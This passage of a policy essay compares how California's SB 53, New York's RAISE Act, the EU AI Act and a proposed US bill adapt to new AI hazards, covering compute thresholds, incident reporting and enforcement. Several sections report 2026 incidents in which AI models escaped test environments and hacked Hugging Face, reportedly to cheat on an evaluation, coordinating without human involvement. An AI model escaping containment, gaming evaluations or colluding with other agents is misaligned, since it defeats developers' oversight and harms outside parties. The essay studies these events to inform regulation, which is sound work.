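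The clause was gone by September. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Another change cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. In place of the attorney general's power, the final law requires the Department of Technology to send the legislature annual recommendations, which change nothing until the legislature acts on them. Governor Newsom's office (2025) presented these recommendations as the law's "responsiveness". In his veto of SB 1047 a year earlier, Newsom had written that AI regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

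New York moved in the opposite direction. In June 2025, its legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which banned developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill gave no agency the power to define "unreasonable". The attorney general could sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

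Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This was fair, since a developer might have learned what "unreasonable" meant only by losing in court. But the legislature could have fixed this by letting an agency define the term.

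Instead, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul proposed replacing the bill with California's text almost word for word. Legislators then negotiated additions, including the 72-hour deadline and an office with broader authority than California's, but the final law left out the ban on unsafe releases.

The sponsors still defended the final Act. Assembly Member Alex Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and not a ceiling on AI safety. When the original bill passed, its Senate sponsor had asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags (Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). That comparison suits the original bill better than the final Act, which is closer to requiring carmakers to publish a seatbelt policy and follow it.

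### Changing the compute threshold, step by step

Suppose officials in both states decide that 10^26 operations is the wrong number. In California, the change would take five steps:

1. The California Department of Technology collects comments. For the first round, it accepted only those that arrived before 1 June 2026.
2. It sends its recommendations to the legislature. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first due date as 1 January 2027.
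3. A legislator introduces a bill, and both houses pass it. Nothing obliges them to.
4. The governor signs it.
5. The new number normally takes effect the following January, unless two thirds of each house vote to make the bill urgent.

SB 53 was introduced in January 2025, signed that September, and took effect in January 2026. At the same pace, a number recommended in January 2027 would bind developers from January 2028.

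New York's rulemaking power would not make this any faster. The Act sets the 10^26 threshold in its text and does not let the office change it, and an implementing rule cannot contradict the statute. The office would have to recommend a new number to the legislature, and its first annual report is due a year after California's. The clause California dropped was much narrower than New York's power, but it would have been more useful here because it covered the definition itself.

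### How soon a fixed threshold goes out of date

The threshold is 10^26 computing operations, regardless of what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so a model as dangerous as one the law covers today may eventually fall below the threshold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, and today's model used C operations, an equally capable model would reach the threshold after log(C / 10^26) / log(r) years and then fall below it.

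For example, suppose a model used 5 × 10^26 operations and the compute needed to match it falls threefold a year. It would fall to 10^26 operations in log 5 / log 3, or about 1.5, years. The threefold rate is an assumption, so the table also shows a slower and a faster rate.

| Compute used today | Falls twofold a year | Falls threefold a year | Falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
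| 5 × 10^26 | 28 months | 18 months | 8 months |
| 10^27 | 40 months | 25 months | 12 months |

California's procedure is slow by this measure. Nineteen months pass between the end of the comment period in June 2026 and a new number in January 2028. At the threefold annual rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost sixfold in that time.

New companies are the most likely to benefit. A developer that has already trained a frontier model remains a "frontier developer", although most of its duties concern only models above the threshold. A start-up that reaches the same capability with less compute has no duties. New York's original bill partly addressed this by covering some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. The amended Act has no such clause.

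California's yearly review may not help either, because the department's task is to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the largest training runs keep growing, the department could reasonably recommend a higher threshold, and models with today's capabilities would fall outside the law even sooner. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

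One argument for leaving older capabilities unregulated is that it spares small companies, and by the time they catch up, society has had a year or two to prepare. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since defenders can use the same models to find and fix their weaknesses, but much less convincing for biological weapons, because those defences take longer to build.

### The test intrusions of 2026

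In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models had exploited a security vulnerability, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. They had worked together through message boards without human involvement, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By the end of September, Google, Anthropic and Meta had also had incidents (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*).

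Developers must report "critical safety incidents", and both states define these with the same list of four. Here is how an intrusion that kills and injures nobody compares with each:

1. **Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury.** The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. This item fails because nobody was hurt, and in any case the models broke into another company's system.
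2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.** The behaviour fits, since the models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one company is very unlikely to come close.
3. **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** OpenAI did lose control of the models, but again nobody was hurt.
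4. **A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.** This needs no injury, so it is the best candidate. But breaking out through a security hole is not obviously deception. The item also excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour, which would give a developer another argument.

The fourth item would be even harder to apply to some of the other incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) found no attempt at concealment in four intrusions by Anthropic's models.

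California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's law probably would not require a report either. Its shorter deadline and "reasonable belief" test bring in reports sooner, but only for the types of incidents the law lists.

Lawmakers had therefore predicted the behaviour but not the form of the warning. They required actual harm for most incidents, and the first serious evidence came from near misses. Both states had earlier drafts that would have done better:

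| Text | Most relevant wording | Would a harmless intrusion count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Loss of control causing death, injury or damage to "money or property" | Probably, if the victim had to pay for repairs |
| SB 53, final | Loss of control causing death or injury | No, according to the state |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Autonomous behaviour that no user requested, or a critical failure of controls, if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Very probably |
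| RAISE Act, amended | Same list as SB 53 | Probably not, without a new rule |

New York's original bill would also have taken effect in time, in March 2026, 90 days after becoming law. OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to report an intrusion in July to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

The narrower list has some advantages, since an office that receives a report every time an AI agent does something unexpected may miss the one that matters. The gap also did little harm this time, because OpenAI made the Hugging Face intrusion public without any legal duty to report it, but the next company may not disclose an incident. *Trust but Verify* explains that SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, and near misses are some of the best evidence there is. The report says California will need to make sure the government gets enough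 information about serious incidents.

California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. An intrusion might appear in the summary, but only if the developer thinks it belongs in the assessment.

### What New York could fix by rule

New York's office could probably close the reporting gap itself. The Act lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that these would help safety and transparency. Without changing the list of critical safety incidents, it could add a separate requirement that developers report any case in which a model enters an outside system without permission.

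New York agencies normally publish a proposed rule and take comments for at least 60 days. If the office moved quickly once the Act took effect, it could have a rule by about April 2027, nine months after OpenAI's disclosure. An emergency rule, which lasts 90 days, could come sooner. California would need a new statute. An ordinary one would take effect in January 2028 at the earliest, 17 months after the disclosure.

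The power is much weaker for anything except information. The office could not use it to raise the fines or redefine a frontier model, and would struggle to use it to ban a release. It could influence safety practices indirectly. Frameworks must already describe how a developer manages risks from internal use, so the office could require them to explain how the developer isolates its test environments. The developer would then have to do what it had written or face a fine, though it could choose to write something undemanding.

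In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require more than reporting. It said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. The company had opposed SB 53 a year earlier. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would find such safeguards harder to afford. SB 53 gave no California agency the power to write the stricter rule that OpenAI wanted.

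The hypothetical electricity blackout would be harder for both states to address. Agents that cooperate in a market may not be committing a cyberattack or any of the listed crimes, and they have not evaded anyone's control if their owners told them to trade. Even a blackout that cost more than $1 billion might therefore fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's office could perhaps require developers to publish whether they test their agents in groups, but it could not require the tests themselves.

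### New York's limit on agency policymaking

New York courts have their own version of the federal worry about delegation. In 1987 the state's Public Health Council restricted smoking in many indoor public places, under a statute that let it deal with any matter affecting public health. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck the restrictions down because the council had made policy that belonged to the legislature. The court relied on four circumstances taken together:

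- The council had exempted bars, small restaurants and conventions for economic and social reasons, not for reasons of health.
- It had written a whole set of rules without legislative guidance, when its job was to fill in details.
- The legislature had repeatedly debated the subject and failed to agree.
- The rules did not draw on any special expertise in health.

The legislature passed its own indoor smoking law about two years later. In 2014 the same court used *Boreali* to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. But in 2018 it upheld a city rule that required flu vaccines for young children in child care, largely because the health board had specific authority over vaccination.

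A rule on reporting test intrusions should survive this test, since the RAISE Act expressly mentions additional reporting. The developers' best argument against it would be that the legislature had a wider list of incidents in June 2025 and replaced it with a narrower one. But the amendment that narrowed the list also gave the office power to ask for more information, so the list looks like a minimum.

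A rule requiring a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down, would be much riskier. Hochul raised the idea in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The Act is about transparency and has no provisions on how to build a model. The office would also have to weigh the benefits of a shutdown against the harm to hospitals and businesses that depend on the model. The worst problem for the office is that the legislature passed a requirement for "appropriate safeguards" in 2025 and repealed it in 2026. A court could easily conclude that legislators had considered binding safety requirements and decided against them. Hochul would be safer asking the legislature for a kill switch statute.

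### Staff and enforcement

New York's office has rulemaking power, but it needs staff to write the rules. The office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), got its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, nine months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company.

The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, though it was still hiring. Neither Spangler nor EconoTimes mentions a proposed rule. Fees from large developers fund the office, so its budget does not depend entirely on the legislature. But its small new staff will have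 to run registration and incident reporting before it can do much else, so a rule by April 2027 seems optimistic.

In September 2026, Newsom used his existing executive powers to order state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Such an order can prepare the state for an attack, but it is a weak way to impose new duties on private companies.

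California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and soon served a subpoena, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products were, and that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

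| Hazard | First clear warning | Legal power to act | First binding measure | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test intrusions, California | July 2026 | No power under SB 53 to make rules about them | None under SB 53 | Attorney general sued in November 2026 |
| Test intrusions, New York | July 2026 | January 2027, for reporting rules | None under the RAISE Act before January 2027 | None |

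The lawsuit came four months after OpenAI's disclosure, sooner than either state could have changed its reporting requirements. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, and California's older consumer law bans unfair and fraudulent business practices, so the state can challenge misleading claims about hazards that legislators never listed. But a lawsuit binds no one until a court rules or the company settles. A reporting rule in New York would cover every frontier developer operating there from the day it took effect, unless federal law displaced it.

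## The EU AI Act: general duties with details added later

In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Act that listed high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and set requirements for each. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do almost any task, because the Commission had not foreseen the need for them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and could not know whether customers would use it to write poems or to rank job applicants, so a list of uses was a poor way to regulate it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added separate rules for general-purpose models. They reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

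The new duties have applied since 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT was released. Legislators were lucky to still be negotiating the Act when it came out. If they had finished in the summer of 2022, the Commission would have had to make a new proposal.

### Who can change each layer

For the most capable models, legislators wrote general duties and left most of the detail to others. According to the European Commission, the main duties of a provider (usually the developer) are to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes from the most powerful models and could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. Unlike California and New York, the EU did not limit the definition to a closed list of dangers or set a minimum number of casualties. Only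 Parliament and the Council can change these duties, and only if the Commission proposes the change.

The duties generally apply to models above the 10^25 threshold in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can change that number by a delegated act, a regulation that it makes under a power granted in the law. *Chapter XI Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure* sets out the steps:

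1. The Commission consults experts from every member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
3. Either of them can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both say in advance that they will not object.

If drafting took six months, a new number would therefore bind companies nine to twelve months after the Commission started work, compared with 19 months under California's procedure. Either Parliament or the Council can also revoke the whole power on its own at any time, whereas it is much harder for the US Congress to take a power back.

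The threshold is also less rigid than California's, because it creates a presumption rather than a definition. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply unless it can demonstrate this. The burden of proof is on the company, as it was under the American drug law of 1938, but an AI company does not have to wait for clearance before releasing its model.

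A model below the threshold can still be covered, because the Commission can designate it individually, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Neither Parliament nor the Council votes on the decision. According to the Commission, the criteria include the model's capabilities, number of users and access to tools. A company whose model is designated can ask for a reassessment only after six months. The Commission's power resembles the American power to designate dangerous financial firms, but it applies to a product rather than a whole company.

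Two further layers explain what the duties mean in practice. The Commission can issue guidelines on its own, without a vote. It published some for systemic-risk models on 18 July 2025, partly to answer companies' complaints about the burden of the Act, as Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reports. The duties took effect 15 days later. Like American guidance, the guidelines do not bind the courts.

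The Code of Practice, also from July 2025, goes into more detail. Independent experts drafted it in just over nine months, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups, and finished about two months after the Act's target date. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. They can cite the Code as evidence that they are meeting their duties, but it gives them no guarantee. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the drafters failed to produce an adequate code by August 2025, a fallback that Dodd-Frank's overdue rule on bankers' pay lacked.

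| Layer | Who can change it | How long a change takes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | 8 months for the Digital Omnibus; over 3 years for the original Act | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Threshold of 10^25 | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Drafting time plus up to 6 months | Apparently unchanged |
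| Designation of one model | Commission | No fixed period | Apparently unused |
| Guidelines | Commission | No fixed period | In use since July 2025 |
| Code of Practice | Experts and companies, with the Commission's AI Office assessing the result | Just over 9 months for the first version | In use since July 2025 |

The Commission has therefore used only the softest layers. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. The official text of 27 July still had the original threshold. There is no sign of a designation, which should be easy to notice because the Commission has to publish a list of systemic-risk models.

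The Commission's caution may be reasonable. Developers have trained many models with more than 10^25 operations, so the threshold's main problem may be that it covers too many models rather than too few. But the caution also means that nobody has tested how fast the delegated power works in practice.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, companies had to obey the duties but the Commission could not enforce them. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to demand information, access and evaluate models, and require companies to reduce risks. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or make it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff.

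The powers arrived days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post, as reported by 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The main steps since then were:

- **24 August:** The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Some requests concern safety, others copyright and transparency, and a misleading answer can lead to a fine.
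- **11 September:** A Commission spokesman tells reporters that the Act is "fully enforced" and that the Commission can recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).
- **14 October:** Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).
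- **4 December:** Bloomberg reports that the AI Office could open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision may slip into January (Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later the Commission is still "currently assessing" the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

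The AI Office could ask about test intrusions without first writing a rule about them. It sent its first requests about a month after OpenAI's disclosure, while New York's office could not have a reporting rule before 2027. But a request for information does not make test environments safer. Formal proceedings in December would begin about five months after the disclosure, and a binding order would come later still. Part of the delay is deliberate, since the AI Office calls private "technical compliance dialogues" with companies its "first tool of choice". These talks may fix a problem sooner than a formal case would, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have.

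It is also uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend, and Euronews raises the question of models that escape from testing. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that an unreleased model was still in testing when it broke into another company's system. The Commission could answer that the duty to assess systemic risks covers how a company develops a model it intends to sell, or that the model was already on sale in Europe, though it would not tell reporters which versions were available in the EU. Merrell's trial tablets of thalidomide reached patients through a similar exemption for testing.

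The EU could respond to the hypothetical electricity blackout sooner than either American state. Under the existing duties, the AI Office could ask each developer what it knew, request access to the models, test them together and require changes. The developers would object that each model is safe alone and the danger comes from how traders combine them. The Act does not clearly settle who must mitigate a risk that no single model creates, so the first company to receive an order would probably challenge it in court.

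### The Digital Omnibus: a postponement and a new ban

The Commission can change only some parts of the AI Act by delegated act. It can add to the list of high-risk uses, for example, but not to the list of banned practices. In 2026 Parliament and the Council used the Digital Omnibus to make two changes that required new legislation. The Commission had proposed the amending law on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July.

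The first change postponed the duties for high-risk uses. Stand-alone systems, such as software for screening job applicants, were due to comply from 2 August 2026 but now have until 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had not set up their authorities in time. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission which office would be their contact point, which was due by August 2025.

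The AI Act's rules will therefore take effect much later for the hazard legislators foresaw than for the one they missed. Duties for job-screening software, which was in the April 2021 proposal, will start 80 months after that proposal. General-purpose models were left out, but their duties started 32 months after ChatGPT's release. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the high-risk duties affect thousands of companies and depend on 27 national governments, while one office in Brussels supervises a few dozen model providers. Still, listing the uses in advance did not help when companies had no finished standards for how to comply.

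The second change was a ban on "nudification" apps, which generate sexual images of real people without their consent. In January 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, caused an international outcry by generating thousands of nude images of people, including minors (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). Negotiators agreed on 7 May to add a ban to the Omnibus, and it has applied since 2 December, about eleven months after the outcry.

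That is close to the best that a legislature can do. A bill to amend the AI Act was already under way, much as Congress already had a draft drug law when Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people. The harm was also visible, easy to describe and almost impossible to defend. There had been a clear warning before January 2026. In September 2023, families in the Spanish town of Almendralejo reported that boys were circulating fake nude images of schoolgirls made with an app. Counting from those reports, the ban took 39 months. Legislators would have few of these advantages in responding to a danger that exists only in a simulation.

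The ban also includes a broad standard. Article 5 of the Act, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), now forbids selling or using systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A tool built for either purpose is illegal. But almost any good image generator could produce such material without safeguards, so legislators used a standard for general tools. A provider breaks the law if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. As filters improve, providers will have to do more without a new law, much as American chemical plants must match the best-performing plants in their industry.

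A ban adopted quickly can still be slow to take effect in practice. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on what the ban requires are open for comment until 8 January 2027, five weeks after companies had to start complying. In late November, 81 members of Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

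| Hazard | First clear warning | Legal power to act | First binding measure | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | November 2022 at the latest | August 2024; enforcement powers from August 2026 | General duties, August 2025 | None so far |
| Test intrusions | July 2026 | August 2026, if the Act covers them | General duties, August 2025, if they cover testing; no order to a company by early December 2026 | None so far |
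| Nudification apps | September 2023 at the latest | July 2026 for the ban | Ban, December 2026 | None so far |

### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues argue in detail for an approach much like the EU's, though they do not analyse EU law specifically. They compare high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a fixed testing procedure. The trade-offs are largely the familiar ones between rules and standards, but they add that rules can encourage box-ticking.

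They recommend that lawmakers begin mainly with principles, watch closely how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. For example, a developer might have to submit a safety case before release, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. As good practices emerge, officials should turn more of them into rules. The recommendation depends on seven assumptions:

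1. Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
3. Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
7. Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

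The events of 2026 support the assumptions about risk and incentives. Few people had planned for models that hack outsiders during their own safety tests. Soares says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a pause to let safety research catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. When rival companies say that development is moving too fast but keep going, competition is probably pushing them further than they think wise. However, Schuett and colleagues admit that bad incentives are not clearly a reason to prefer principles to rules. A company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle honestly may also look for loopholes in a rule.

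The assumption that regulators can judge companies' practices more easily than they can write detailed rules is harder to assess. The European record supports the half about rules, since writing the details for high-risk uses took so long that legislators had to postpone the duties. There is much less evidence that the AI Office can judge practices well. It found the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, but noticing missing information is much easier than deciding whether a test environment is secure enough. A unit of 36 people would struggle to examine the safety work of every major developer. Parliament and the Council seem to have shared this worry, since the Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. New York's tiny new office is in a much weaker position.

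Whether developers can bear uncertainty depends on which developers the law covers. Schuett and colleagues had in mind a handful of very large companies with lawyers and money, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most relevant providers signed the Code despite its limited legal effect. But Meta refused in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty, although it could plainly afford to comply. The EU's threshold is also lower than California's and has no minimum revenue, so it can reach smaller developers, for whom a fine or a long dispute would be a much greater threat. Raising the threshold would make it more likely that the covered developers can bear uncertainty, but it would also release some capable models from the duties.

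### The case for rules

Critics object that vague duties let companies decide what compliance means. Under the Code, each company writes its own safety framework and sets the level of risk it considers acceptable. The AI Office can disagree, which gives it much more power over these frameworks than California's officials have. But so far it has not publicly rejected one. If it settles its concerns in private, other developers do not learn what was inadequate, and the public cannot tell whether the regulator is strict or lenient. A published decision against OpenAI or Anthropic would show every developer what the duty to mitigate systemic risks requires in at least one situation.

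Rules can also give companies certainty, and Schuett and colleagues accept this as a reason to prefer them when legal certainty is a key policy aim. They add two other conditions that favor rules: adequate safety measures already exist and lawmakers can describe them, and people outside the leading companies can improve on those measures. American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules from in-house experts, and officials later added a more principle-based approach. AI regulators do not yet have comparable expertise.

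The Omnibus somewhat weakens the argument from certainty, because a rule is predictable only if people believe the legislature will keep it. The high-risk duties had a precise date for two years, and legislators postponed it six days before it arrived. Companies that had prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had waited gained from the delay.

The critics' case is strongest where officials already know what they want, as with reporting. Even Schuett and colleagues thought in 2024 that lawmakers could already specify what information developers must report. A rule could require developers to tell the AI Office within days whenever a model enters an outside system without permission. Such a rule would be short and easy to check, and nobody would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Officials would also not have to rely on a company's blog to learn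 of the next intrusion.

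## Federal AI bills in the United States and the arguments over them

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a U.S. reporting rule of a kind the EU lacks. Their bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), would give developers 72 hours to report any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not it injured anyone. The bill would almost certainly have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident need not involve harm. It also objects that the government could act only on very large dangers. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

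### Broad remedies and a fixed list of dangers

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office calls this rulemaking authority "narrow", but only some of the clauses are narrow.

| Clause | What officials could decide | Broad or specific |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of catastrophic risk | Nothing; only Congress could add to the three listed kinds | Specific |
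| Rule on safety frameworks, due in 180 days | The minimum that every large developer's framework must contain | Broad, but only for the listed risks |
| Rule on outside verifiers, due in 180 days | Who gets a licence, and how verifiers must work | Broad |
| Rule on modifications, due in 180 days | Which changes to a model or framework trigger new disclosures | Specific |
| Coverage thresholds | Whether to raise them | Specific |
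| Verifiers' test of a developer | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | Broad |
| Emergency orders | Which parts of a model's development or use to stop | Broad remedy, specific trigger |

The FRONTIER Act would give officials a wide choice of methods against a short list of dangers. The list closely follows California's and New York's (weapons, attacks or crimes by unsupervised AI, and escape from control), with the same minimum for casualties and damage. The Clean Air Act of 1970 did almost the reverse, letting the EPA choose the pollutants but giving it little say over how strictly to control them.

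All three rules would have to go through notice and comment. Comparable rules have taken years, so the Under Secretary would probably miss the 180-day deadline. A late rule on frameworks would do limited harm, because the bill itself lists nine subjects that a framework must cover. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework a year after enactment even if the agency had not issued the rule. The fine is up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a developer that ignored its framework for a month could owe about $30 million.

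The clause on thresholds contradicts itself. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Such advances let developers reach a dangerous capability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the Under Secretary may only raise it. If officials found in 2029 that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, they would have to report to Congress that the threshold was too high and wait for lawmakers to change it.

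The one-way limit stops an agency from extending its own power to thousands of small companies and protects the bill from one kind of lawsuit. Congress could get most of that protection by letting the agency lower the number, but not below a fixed minimum, say 10^25, and keeping the separate test of company size. Even an increase can't take effect until 180 days after the agency publishes the final rule.

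### Licensed verifiers

The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. This would apply to frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The verifier would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months on whether the developer was reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

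"Acceptable" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a hypothetical model might be expected to add $200 billion to the economy but could cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of disaster were 1%, for an expected loss of $50 billion, but fail if it were 5%, for an expected loss of $250 billion. The verifier therefore has to know whether the chance is above or below 4%, and nobody can currently estimate it that precisely. The danger statute in the first section left "unreasonable" undefined. This bill defines the equivalent term, but the definition requires a calculation that may be impossible.

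The verifiers are still the most adaptable part of the bill. Each would have to explain in its licence application how its methods will keep up with the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete. A verifier that concluded that a new capability had made an earlier favourable report wrong would have to say so within seven days, without prior notice and comment. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

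The bill is much less clear about what the developer must do with the advice. The developer has 14 days to describe how it has responded or plans to respond, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The bill sets fines for refusing access, missing a report or misleading the government, but none for leaving a weakness unrepaired. The Under Secretary might close this gap by regulation, since the verification rule must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", though a developer would argue that those words concern the verifiers.

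Developers would also choose their own verifier. This arrangement could reward lenient verifiers, as banks before 2008 could choose a lenient regulator. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and yearly reports by the GAO. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But victims of a disaster could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

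If the Under Secretary finished the licensing rule on time, in month 6, and licensed the first verifier three months later, developers would have until month 21 to hire one, and the first report could come as late as month 27. If the rule instead took four years, about the average in the GAO's 2009 sample, the first report could come in month 69. The bill has no fallback for a late rule, whereas the 1990 clean air law made plants apply for individual permits when the EPA was late.

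### Emergency orders

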